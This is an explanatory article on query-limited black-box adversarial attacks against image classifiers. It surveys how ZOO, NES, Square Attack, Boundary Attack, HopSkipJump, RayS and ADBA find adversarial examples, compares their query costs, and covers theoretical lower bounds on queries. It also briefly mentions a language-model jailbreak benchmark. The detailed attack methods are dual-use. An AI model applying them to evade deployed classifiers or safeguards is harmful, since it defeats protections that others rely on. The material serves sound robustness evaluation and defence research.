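# Query-limited black-box attackers and what robustness against them is worth

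## What it means to limit an attacker's queries

A query-limited black-box attacker tries to make a machine-learning model fail without seeing inside it, by sending it a limited number of inputs and reading the replies. This attacker is realistic because companies offer many of their models this way, through an API (a programming interface that takes a customer's input and sends back an output). Several kinds of defence depend on the limit. They leave in place the inputs on which the model fails, but try to make finding them take more queries than the attacker has. How much this makes a model robust, rather than just harder to attack, depends a good deal on exactly what the limit covers.

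### Adversarial examples and adversarial risk

A small image classifier might take a photograph and return one of ten labels, such as cat, dog or ship. If the photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10, a dataset researchers have used for years to test defences, has this format. An attacker may be able to change a correctly labelled picture of a cat so that the classifier returns "dog", without changing any number by more than 8. A person would hardly see the difference. The changed picture is called an adversarial example.

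The 8 in the cat example is the perturbation bound ε, the largest change the attacker may make under a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the bound in the example is ε = 8/255 when colour values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. Let x be the original picture, h(x) its correct label and f the classifier. Then x′ is an adversarial example if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ h(x).

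One cat is an anecdote. For the classifier as a whole, Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, define the adversarial risk as

AR(f, ε) = P[there is a γ with ‖γ‖ ≤ ε such that f(X + γ) ≠ h(X)],

where X is a picture drawn at random from those the classifier is meant for. Pictures that it gets wrong without any help count too, since γ may be zero. Benchmarks usually report the complement, robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures that stay correct under attack. It holds for one value of ε only, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) warns that the curves of two models can cross, so that the better model at one bound is the worse one at another. It is also an average. A robust accuracy of 90%, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, tells the reader nothing about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

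### Existing and being found

The definition of adversarial risk doesn't involve an attacker. It depends only on whether there is an allowed perturbation γ that makes the classifier misclassify the input, which is hard to check. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a cat picture can take up to 17 permitted values, so the number of allowed variants can have about 3,780 digits, and only one of them has to be misclassified for such a γ to exist. In practice, people run a particular attack and count its successes. If the attack fails on the cat picture, either no adversarial example exists or the attack missed it.

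A model with no adversarial examples within the bound is safe from every attacker, whatever they know and however many queries they make, but a model that withstands one attacker may still have adversarial examples that the attacker failed to find. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's "obscurity" to an attacker as its true adversarial risk minus the risk that this attacker manages to demonstrate. They measured this gap on published defences, using an attack that needs no gradients and instead uses the model's outputs at nearby points to estimate how to change the input. A denoising defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had kept 75% accuracy under the earlier evaluation but dropped to 0% under this attack. A defence that applied random transformations to the picture fell from 36%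 to under 1%. The same attack could not noticeably reduce the 47% accuracy of a model trained on adversarial examples.

Most of the failed defences made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. A query limit deliberately relies on adversarial examples being hard to find. The defender accepts that adversarial versions of the cat image exist and bets that no attacker will find one within the allowed number of queries.

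### Why settle for less

Betting that attackers will be limited to queries looks more attractive given how hard it is to defend against stronger attackers. In the strictest standard test, the attacker has white-box access, which means knowing everything about the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). The attacker can use these to compute a gradient, which shows how to change all 3,072 values at once to lower the score for "cat" most quickly. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It ranks each model by its lowest known robust accuracy, which is below its AutoAttack score if someone has since found a better attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on the leaderboard gets 94.78% of unchanged pictures right and 0.0% under attack.

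| Test | Unchanged pictures | Under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench, April 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench, April 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

These are the best models on each list. CIFAR-100 has the same small pictures with a hundred labels, and the ImageNet row comes from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. There has been real progress since the 2018 model that made adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) the standard method, which scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10. But the best model there, which needed 300 million extra synthetic images, still loses about 20 pictures in every 100 that it would otherwise get right. Bunzel notes that the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Defenses also reduce ordinary accuracy. Across 186 defended models,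 Bunzel found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, compared with undefended models of the same or a similar architecture.

Even these figures may overstate how robust the defences are. The ImageNet score comes from AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse, the technique behind that score, dropped from 75.28% to 73.10% on CIFAR-10 when RobustBench recorded an attack better suited to it. Another entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% after a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a surrogate model they own and sends them to the target. The surrogate in this case was the model on which the defence had been built.

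A company whose classifier is 94.78% accurate can accept lower accuracy, though a determined attacker can still succeed on a fifth of its pictures. Alternatively, it can keep the classifier as it is, guard the weights and limit queries. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar shift in attention from white-box defence, which had proved difficult, to attackers who have only an API. API calls already cost money, and *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) gives this as the reason attackers try to use few of them.

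### What a budget has to state

In research on attacks, a limit of 1,000 queries usually means 1,000 per input. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) explains that, by convention, an attack counts as a failure if it has not fooled the model on a given picture within the limit. An attacker with 10,000 pictures could therefore make up to ten million queries. A company is more likely to count by account and by day. If it allows 1,000 per account per day, someone with 50 accounts can make 1.5 million queries in a month. Designers of stateful defences, which remember past queries and react to suspicious ones, have to make a similar choice. Feng and colleagues list some that keep a separate memory for each account and others that keep one for all users, because a Sybil attacker (one person behind many accounts) can easily get round the first kind.

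Theorists often count an attacker's queries in total, across all pictures. Głuch and Urbanke let the attacker make a fixed number of queries first, then require a perturbation for every possible picture, with no further access to the classifier. Their query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which this works well enough. They mention counting per picture as an equally valid choice. The two counts can differ greatly, because what an attacker learns about the classifier from one picture may help with the next. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a safety test for language models, sets a very small limit by assuming an attacker who submits one prompt and sees one response. The testers try several disguised versions of each harmful request, but their attacker can't use one reply to adjust the next prompt.

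The information in each reply matters as much as the number of queries. With score access, the classifier returns a confidence for some or all labels, perhaps "cat 81%, dog 12%", so the attacker can see when a change to the image lowers the 81%. With label-only access, it returns just "cat", and the attacker sees no difference until the label changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same distinction for language models, between an attacker who receives scores for every token (a word or piece of a word) and one who receives only the finished text. An early experiment shows how much this difference can matter. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked an ImageNet classifier at ε = 0.05, each time aiming for a wrong label picked in advance.

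| What each reply contained | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial image API of the time charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance. At that rate, the median attack costs under $30 if the attacker sees all the probabilities and about $6,500 if the attacker sees only labels. These costs are for 2018 algorithms, and two years later the low-budget label-only attack already used query limits below 1,000.

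Such a table partly reflects how much work has gone into each kind of attack, so it doesn't establish how much each kind of reply helps an attacker. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found hardly any designed for replies that give scores for the top few labels. They adapted existing methods to that case and beat earlier attacks, but still did worse than attacks that see only a label. An attacker who sees scores can always ignore them, so the extra information cannot make the task harder. People had worked less on that problem. Any measured query count may likewise be higher than necessary, because it comes from the best attack written so far.

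Attackers also differ in what they know before the first query. Suya and colleagues classify them by how closely their data resemble the training data, whether they have enough data to train a usable surrogate, and whether they can download a suitable public model. The public model could matter most for the cat classifier, because if the company started from one, the attacker can do most of the work on a copy. But *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested eleven black-box attacks on models that read marked ballots and found that transfer attacks mostly failed and that the most effective attack used scores.

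"Black-box" does not imply a query limit. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, inside a sealed part of the processor, where its weights stay hidden but nobody counts the queries. At the opposite extreme, they describe a malware author who cannot query the victim's scanner at all and has one chance to get past it.

### Queries and computing power

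Cryptographers also protect things that an attacker could in principle find, by relying on limits to the attacker's computing power. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to classifiers. Each picture comes with a short digital signature and the key for checking it. The key is encoded so that small changes cannot turn it into another key, and the classifier rejects any picture whose signature does not match. Adversarial examples still exist, because every altered picture has some valid signature, but producing one means forging that signature, which no attacker with realistic computing power can do if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The task is artificial, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether anything similar would work for ordinary images.

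A query limit restrains a different attacker, one who lacks information rather than computing power. Someone with ten queries and unlimited computing power would get past the signature check, because the key comes with the picture and they can test forgeries on their own machine. The attacker in Głuch and Urbanke has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the particular training examples or any random choices made in training. If the classifier was trained without randomness, an attacker who also had the training set would need no queries, because they could retrain the classifier and search the copy. Without the training set, the attacker has to get the missing information from the replies, and a reply that gives one of ten possible labels carries at most 3.3 bits, however much computing power the attacker has.

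A company can limit the queries an attacker sends to its model, but not the computation the attacker does on its own machines. More computation can replace some queries, by training surrogates or choosing each query more carefully. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider the extreme case of an attacker who sends a batch of inputs without having seen any model. The inputs must be hard to tell from natural ones, but no ε limits how far they can differ. The paper proves that for every classification task that can be learned with modest resources, a defender with roughly the square of the attacker's computing power can publish a model that withstands every such attacker, or an attacker with roughly the square of the defender's computing power has a single attack that defeats every such defender, or both. If only the attack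 exists for a task, limiting queries does not help a weaker defender, because the attacker does not need any.

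## How attackers search without gradients

An attacker who cannot compute a gradient has to try changes to a picture and see how the classifier's replies change. With score access, the attacker usually tracks the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. If the classifier returns "cat 81%, dog 12%" for a picture of a cat, the margin is 0.69, and the attack succeeds once it drops below zero. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reduces score-based attacks to a single loop. The attacker proposes a changed picture within the bound, queries it, keeps it if the margin is the lowest so far, and stops on success or when the queries run out. Attacks differ mostly in how the attacker picks the next proposal, which can itself take many queries.

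### One number at a time

The most direct approach is to measure the gradient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, raise one of the picture's numbers by a small amount h and query, then lower it by h and query again. The slope for number i is

ĝᵢ = [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to reduce and eᵢ stands for a change of 1 to number i alone. This is a central difference, and it costs two queries. For f they use a margin between logarithms of probabilities, because a well-trained classifier often puts nearly all its confidence on one label. They set h to 0.0001, much less than one colour level (about 0.004), so a service that rounds pictures to ordinary colour values would erase the change.

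ImageNet pictures are usually 224 pixels wide and high, so each has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. At two queries per number, one complete gradient takes 301,056 queries. Inception-v3, the classifier in the ZOO experiments, takes larger pictures and would need 536,406. An attack can take hundreds of gradient steps, so nobody estimates the complete gradient at every step.

ZOO avoids this by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. In each round the attacker picks 128 numbers, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and changes only those. The attacker also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to fit the picture, so there are only 3,072 numbers to choose. With at most 1,500 rounds, or about 384,000 queries, Chen, Zhang and colleagues fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of their pictures. They then returned to a picture of a bagel on which the attack had failed,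 and after 15,227 rounds, or roughly 3.9 million queries, they got it labelled "grand piano", a label to which the classifier had originally given a probability of 0.0006%.

### Many numbers at once

Ilyas and colleagues change every number in the picture at the same time. Their method, NES (natural evolution strategies), starts with a pattern of random noise u. The attacker queries the picture with a little of this noise added and again with the same noise subtracted. The difference between the two scores is the slope along u. After doing this for m patterns, the attacker adds them up, each weighted by its slope:

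ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ.

Here F is the probability of the label the attacker wants, and σ, set to 0.001, controls the strength of the noise. Fifty pairs take 100 queries, whatever the picture's size. The attacker then moves every number by 0.01 in the direction estimated from ĝ to raise F, clips the result to the perturbation bound and starts again. The median for this attack is 11,550 queries, which is 231 steps if each gradient takes 50 queries, as the paper's text implies, or about 115 if each takes 100, as its pseudocode implies.

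### Why a rough gradient is enough

A hundred queries can't reveal much about a gradient with 150,528 components, one for each number in the picture. On average, one random direction captures 1/d of the gradient's squared length, where d is the number of components. At two queries per direction, a hundred queries cover fifty directions, which capture 50/d. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about √(50/150,528) = 0.018, which puts them almost at right angles. A perfect estimate would have a cosine of 1, and a useless one would have a cosine of 0.

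A rough gradient estimate still works because the attacker's queries are limited. A small step along the estimate makes about 1.8% as much progress as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the queries needed to compute one exact gradient are enough for 3,010 rough steps, which together make about 55 times as much progress as the single exact step. The errors point in a different random direction each time and partly cancel, while the useful parts add up.

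The perturbation bound also allows much larger changes than an attacker needs. Changing every number in an Inception-v3 picture by 0.05 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 26, while the white-box attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison needed an average of 0.37. An attacker can therefore waste nearly all of the allowed change and still fool the classifier. There is less room for waste when a classifier takes larger changes to fool, and the ImageNet counts in this section all come from ordinary, undefended classifiers.

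Finally, the attacker rarely needs the size of each slope. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that one well-known white-box attack uses only their signs.

### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating slopes. The attacker first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by the full ε at random. Each round after that uses one query. The attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, sets the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original, keeping the change only if the margin falls. On a 224-pixel picture, the squares start about 50 pixels wide and shrink on a fixed schedule to 3 pixels near the end of a 10,000-query budget.

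Like the gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues, Square Attack still works where gradients are useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained digit classifier at an ℓ2 bound of 2.5. A white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left the classifier with 36.0% robust accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack, which sees only the classifier's scores, left it with 2.4%. RobustBench's AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason, even though AutoAttack is a white-box evaluation.

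### Searching with labels only

When an attacker can see only the classifier's label, that label doesn't show how close an image is to being misclassified. To attack a picture of a cat, the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) therefore starts with random noise that the classifier labels as something other than a cat. It gradually turns the noise into the cat picture while keeping the label wrong. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step, which leaves the distance to the original picture unchanged, and then a small step towards the original. If the label becomes "cat", the attacker goes back. Where the boundary between right and wrong labels is nearly flat, about half the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side, so a much lower share means the steps are too long.

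The attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture before it stopped improving on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50. The final perturbations were about as small as those from white-box attacks. Most of those queries were spent reducing differences that people already couldn't see. In one example, which started from a photograph of a Dalmatian, people could clearly recognise the original cat after around 10,000 queries, though the classifier still labelled the image as the dog.

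The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, but a failed step also tells the attacker something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of reply. Each round has three parts:

1. **Binary search.** The attacker blends the wrongly labelled picture half and half with the original and queries the blend. If the label is still wrong, the boundary lies nearer the original, and otherwise it lies on the other side of the blend. Each query halves the remaining gap. At the paper's tolerance for ℓ2, d^(−3/2), a 224-pixel picture needs 26 halvings.
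2. **Direction.** From the point x on the boundary, the attacker tries B tiny random steps δu_b and records φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ_b − φ̄) u_b, where φ̄ is the average of the φ_b. It adds up the steps that led to a wrong label and subtracts the others, so it points into the region of wrong labels. Subtracting φ̄ corrects for the binary search having stopped slightly to one side of the boundary.
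3. **Step.** In round t the attacker moves along ĝ by the current distance to the original divided by √t, halving this until the label is wrong. The next binary search then pulls the picture back towards the original, ideally to a nearer point on the boundary.

Since B is 100√t in round t, 1,000 queries allow about five rounds. After that many queries, the median ℓ2 distance from the original image on ImageNet was 9.75, compared with 36.86 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries, the distances were 0.84 and 2.71.

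Labels alone give a surprisingly good estimate of the direction. If the boundary is flat over such small steps, 100 labels give a cosine of about √(2 × 100 / πd) = 0.021 on a 224-pixel picture, compared with 0.018 from fifty pairs of scores. A label carries less information than a score, but each label tests a new direction, while scores are used in pairs to test one. Label-only attacks need more queries largely because they start far from the original picture and have to return to the boundary in every round.

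Several later attacks skip the direction estimate. *DeltaBound Attack* (Rossi, 2022) describes attacks that measure how far they must go in a given direction before the label changes, then look for the direction with the shortest distance. Measuring this distance takes a binary search, but checking whether a new direction reaches a label change sooner takes only one query, at the old distance along the new direction. One such attack, RayS, considers only directions that move every input value up or down by the same amount. It searches them by flipping the signs of whole blocks of values, starting with large blocks.

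*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) keeps these blocks but compares two new directions with each other. The attacker tries both at the same distance, and if only one fools the classifier, the attacker chooses it. At a distance where each has an even chance of succeeding, half of all tries separate them, so a comparison takes two tries on average. That is four queries, while RayS's binary search takes about ten. The calculation treats the two directions as independent, which they may not be, but the measured average was 3.4 to 3.9 queries per round across six classifiers.

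### What the attacker can assume about pictures

All these attacks need fewer queries if the attacker guesses in advance what a successful perturbation looks like. Neighbouring pixels tend to matter in similar ways, so the attacker can search only smooth or blocky patterns. In ZOO's coarse 32-by-32 pattern space, a full set of central differences takes 6,144 queries instead of 536,406. A gradient estimate from fifty random directions within that space has a cosine of about 0.13 with the part of the gradient that such patterns can express, seven times higher than in the full picture. Feng and colleagues describe QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that draws its noise from a similarly reduced space. A surrogate model can also suggest likely directions.

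Andriushchenko and colleagues measured how much the shape of the change matters by altering one part of Square Attack at a time, on the same ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each colour a single sign within the square reduced it to 73. They argue that squares work well because the early layers of these classifiers scan the picture through small square windows, and a square covers more complete windows than any other shape of the same area.

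The choice of opening stripes also relies on a lot of knowledge about such classifiers. On VGG-16, the median successful attack took a single query, so at least half of the successful attacks needed no search.

A wrong guess can rule out the adversarial examples the attacker is looking for. This happened with the bagel, where ZOO found nothing in the coarse pattern and had to move to finer ones. Guesses matter less when there is less to search. Rossi keeps only the smoothest tenth of the possible patterns for ImageNet but nine tenths for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. On that classifier, switching from plain noise to smoothed noise left the average distance at 0.79.

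### Query counts on ImageNet

The table below is historical and its newest row dates from 2024, but the basic methods have lasted. In 2026, Fu and colleagues still divide score-based attacks into gradient estimation and random search.

| Attack | Replies | Aim and classifier | Norm and bound | Success | Median queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Scores | Any wrong label, Inception-v3 | ℓ2, no fixed bound | 88.9% | None given (limit about 384,000) | Chen, Zhang and colleagues |
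| NES, 2018 | Scores | Chosen label, Inception-v3 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 | Ilyas and colleagues |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100.0% | 11 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Square Attack, 2019 | Scores | Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 5 | 99.3% | 170 | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack, 2017 | Labels | Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | ℓ2, no fixed bound | None given | None given (mean about 1.2 million) | Brendel and colleagues |
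| HopSkipJump, 2019 | Labels | Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 12.7% | 401 | Wang and colleagues |
| RayS, 2020 | Labels | Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 98.8% | 721 | Wang and colleagues |
| ADBA-md, 2024 | Labels | Any wrong label, ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.3% | 273 | Wang and colleagues |

ADBA-md is the version of ADBA designed to pick the even-chance distance. The last three rows can be compared fairly directly because they come from one test with a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, but most of the other rows can't.

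Part of the drop from 11,550 queries to 11 reflects an easier goal, since NES had to produce one particular label out of a thousand and Square Attack could produce any wrong one. Bandits, a later gradient-estimation attack, is a fairer comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured its median at 136 queries on the same classifier with the same goal as Square Attack, about twelve times Square Attack's median. The classifier also matters, since Square Attack's median was 24 on Inception-v3.

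Bounds in different norms aren't equivalent either. On a 224-pixel picture, an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 allows an ℓ2 distance of up to 19, nearly four times the bound of 5 in the other Square Attack row. ZOO and the Boundary Attack keep shrinking the perturbation, with no bound at which to stop. Ilyas and colleagues declined to compare their query counts directly with ZOO's, partly because the norms differed.

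HopSkipJump's row is also doubtful because the attack's inventors reported much better results. On a ResNet-50, they measured a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half the pictures were well within 0.05. Wang and colleagues got only 12.7% within 0.05 after 10,000. They used 1,000 pictures, while the inventors used 100 from ten classes, and the weights or settings may also have differed, but these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues developed a competing attack, so their rerun is weak evidence of how well HopSkipJump can do.

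### The pictures that ran out of queries

Even within one test, the median can be misleading. HopSkipJump's median of 401 queries is lower than RayS's 721, although HopSkipJump failed on seven out of eight pictures. Papers usually calculate the median and the mean from successful attacks only, so both leave out pictures on which the attack used all 10,000 queries and failed. If those failures were included, HopSkipJump's median would be more than 10,000.

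Dividing total queries by the number of successes gives a better idea of how many queries an attack needs. In Wang and colleagues' test, HopSkipJump averaged 1,220 queries on the 127 pictures where it succeeded and used 10,000 on each of the other 873. That is about 70,000 queries per adversarial example. The same calculation gives about 1,365 for RayS and 756 for ADBA-md.

Leaving failures out of the average query count can also make the better attack look worse. On Inception-v3 with an ℓ2 bound of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA averaged 651. But SimBA had failed on 35.5% of the pictures and Square Attack on 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many hard pictures that SimBA's left out. Andriushchenko and colleagues recalculated the averages using only pictures on which all three attacks in the comparison had succeeded, and Square Attack's fell to 352, while SimBA's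 was 647.

For a defender choosing a query limit, the share of pictures successfully attacked within that limit is more useful than any average. With 1,000 queries per picture, both versions of ADBA succeeded on about 90% and RayS on about 80%, while the three older label-only attacks in the test stayed below 30%. Attackers who don't care which picture they use can reduce their queries per success by giving up early. ADBA-md succeeded on about half of all the ResNet-50 pictures within 273 queries, so an attacker who stopped at that point on each picture would need at most 550 queries per success, compared with 756 for one who continued to 10,000.

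## How many queries any attacker must make

Every measured query count comes from a particular attack, so a better attack could lower it. A defender who wants to rely on a limit of 1,000 queries needs a lower bound, a proof that no attack can succeed within that limit. Głuch and Urbanke developed a general way to prove such bounds. On a few artificial tasks, their bounds grow with the size of the training set or the number of input values. For anything like a real image classifier, they guarantee only that an attacker needs a handful of queries.

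### What the attacker has to achieve

The classifier sorts pictures into two classes, say cats and dogs, and each query gets a yes-or-no answer to the question "is this a cat?". The attacker can compute without limit and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training sample S. After q queries, each of which may depend on earlier answers, the attacker has to settle on a perturbation rule r. The rule assigns every possible picture an altered version within ε, measured in the ℓ2 norm. Its success is the share of pictures whose altered version the classifier gets wrong:

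AR(f, r) = P[f(r(X)) ≠ h(X)].

The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker achieves

P[AR(f_S, r) ≥ ½ · AR(f_S, ε)] ≥ 0.99,

where f_S is the classifier that the algorithm learns from S, and the outer probability is over the random choice of S. AR(f_S, ε) is the adversarial risk, which is the most a white-box attacker could achieve. If a white-box attacker could fool the classifier on 60% of pictures, the black-box attacker needs a rule that fools it on 30%, and has to find one for 99% of training samples.

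The attacker gets no further queries after choosing the rule, because Głuch and Urbanke had in mind attackers who use their queries to train a surrogate model. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) set the attacker the harder goal of finding an adversarial example for every given point that has one.

### Counting the answers

An attacker with no queries has to pick one rule and use it against whatever classifier training produced. Let p be the best chance of success that any single rule has, over the random choice of training sample. With one query, the attacker can prepare two rules and let the answer decide between them. Two queries have four possible sequences of answers, so they allow at most four rules, and q queries allow at most 2^q. Each rule works for at most a fraction p of training samples, so together they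 cover at most 2^q · p. The attacker has to cover 0.99, which gives

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / p).

The main theorem is that every attacker needs at least 20 queries if no single rule works against more than one in a million of the classifiers that training might have produced. More computing power doesn't lower this number, because the proof relies only on counting the possible sequences of answers.

Głuch and Urbanke prove the theorem using entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify something. They conclude that a classifier is safer from query-limited attackers when its decision boundary, which separates the inputs it labels as cats from those it labels as dogs, depends unpredictably on the training sample.

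The logarithm makes large guarantees very hard to get. To guarantee 1,000 queries, p has to be below about 10^−301. The true query complexity can be far above the bound, because the bound allows for queries that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities, and such queries may not exist. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calculates how many queries an evaluator needs when testing random inputs. If one input in a thousand triggers a hidden fault, the evaluator needs 1,000 queries on average to find one, whereas log₂(1,000) is only about 10.

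### Nearest neighbours on two lines

The theorem gives a large bound for one very simple learning algorithm, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training point. Głuch and Urbanke put the two classes on two parallel line segments in the plane, each of length m, a distance z apart, with about one random training point per unit of length. The classifier makes mistakes where the training points on one segment leave a wide gap, because an input in the middle of the gap may be closer to a training point on the other segment. An attacker who can move inputs by z/10 can exploit gaps longer than about 1.79z.

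The gaps fall at random, and a query in one place gives no information about gaps far away. The attacker therefore has to learn about the whole length of both segments to aim every input at the nearest gap. The chance that a fixed rule aims well enough shrinks exponentially with m, the size of the training set, so by the counting argument the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to m.

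However, the proof only covers an attacker who wants more than half the white-box risk, and how much more depends on z. This matters because an attacker can push every input straight towards the other segment without any queries. The formulas in the proof imply that, when z = 3, this achieves roughly four fifths of the white-box risk. The fraction drops to half only when z is about 15, where even a white-box attacker succeeds on only a few inputs in a trillion.

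The order-m bound also doesn't protect individual inputs, because it applies to an attacker who wants a rule for all inputs at once. To change the label of one particular point, an attacker only has to search for a gap near it, and the number of queries this takes doesn't grow with m.

A different learning algorithm can remove the protection. If the classifier separates the two segments with a straight line, the attacker can find two points on the line by binary search and work out the whole line from them. The number of queries then doesn't depend on the number of training points. A support vector machine, which puts the line as far as possible from both classes, has no adversarial examples at z/10 once there are enough training points. Its query complexity is zero because even a white-box attacker can't succeed. Since both very weak and very robust classifiers can have low query complexity,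 the measure means little without the adversarial risk.

### A patch of errors on a sphere

The second task has many dimensions, as pictures do. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, a small neural network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. Głuch and Urbanke cite earlier experiments in which such a network, trained on a million points in 500 dimensions, had an estimated error rate of 10^−20. An attacker who could move each input by about 0.18 could still fool it on half of them.

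A quadratic network errs wherever its ellipsoid and the ideal boundary disagree, and the shape of this region can be complicated. The main proof replaces the region with a single round patch that covers 1% of one sphere and lies in a random direction. With ε at about 2.3/√d, a white-box attacker can move half of the points on that sphere into the patch, but a black-box attacker must first find the patch.

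A rule aimed at one patch works less well against any patch in a nearly perpendicular direction. In high dimensions, almost all pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so p shrinks exponentially with d and the bound is of order d. One attack uses a number of queries of the same order. The attacker queries random points on both spheres, averages those that the classifier gets wrong, and pushes every input towards the average.

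| Errors | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | At least order d queries | Proved, for attackers who need nearly all of the white-box risk |
| One patch | Order d queries are enough | Proved, for half of the white-box risk |
| k patches in independent directions | At least order d queries | Depends on an unproved conjecture |
| k patches in a linked arrangement | At least order d/k queries | Depends on the same conjecture |
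| Real quadratic network with 1% errors | At least as hard as one patch | Conjectured |
| Real quadratic network | Order d² queries are enough | Conjectured, because about d² numbers describe an ellipsoid |

The two middle rows rest on the conjecture that finding a patch of 1/k the size still takes order d queries, even if the attacker needs to achieve only 1/(2k) of the white-box risk, with a probability of only 1/(3k).

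The constant left out of "order d" is very small here. The proof treats two directions as nearly perpendicular if the angle between them is within 1.8 degrees of 90. For d = 150,528, the size of an ImageNet picture, this gives a lower bound of about 110 queries. In 500 dimensions, nearly half of all directions fall outside that range, and the proof gives no bound. A more careful proof could probably give a stronger bound.

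The result shows that limiting queries can help in principle. Against an unlimited attacker, no classifier with a 1% error rate on this task can be robust to perturbations much larger than order 1/d. The patch model withstands perturbations of order 1/√d from query-limited attackers, which is √d times larger.

### Accuracy as protection

Głuch and Urbanke also prove a bound that doesn't depend on a particular shape of data. It applies to classifiers that are accurate on natural pictures but still have many adversarial examples. The theorem has three conditions:

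- With probability 0.99, training produces a classifier with an error rate of at most δ.
- With probability 0.99, its adversarial risk is at least η.
- For every point within ε of a natural picture, the chance that the trained classifier gets it wrong is at most Cδ, where C is a constant.

The query complexity is then at least log₂(η / (3Cδ)).

The third condition limits what an attacker can do without queries. Whichever altered picture a fixed rule chooses, it fools at most a fraction Cδ of the classifiers that training might have produced. Averaged over those classifiers, the rule therefore succeeds on about Cδ of all pictures, while the attacker needs at least η/2. By Markov's inequality, a fraction that averages Cδ can reach η/2 at most 2Cδ/η of the time. So p is at most about 2Cδ/η, and the counting argument then gives the minimum number of queries.

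Some researchers had argued that accuracy and robustness conflict, but here greater accuracy raises the bound. It does so very slowly, as these values for η = 0.5 and C = 1 show:

| Error rate δ | Queries guaranteed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 2 |
| 0.1% | about 7 |
| One in a million | about 17 |
| 10^−20 | about 64 |
| 10^−302 | about 1,000 |

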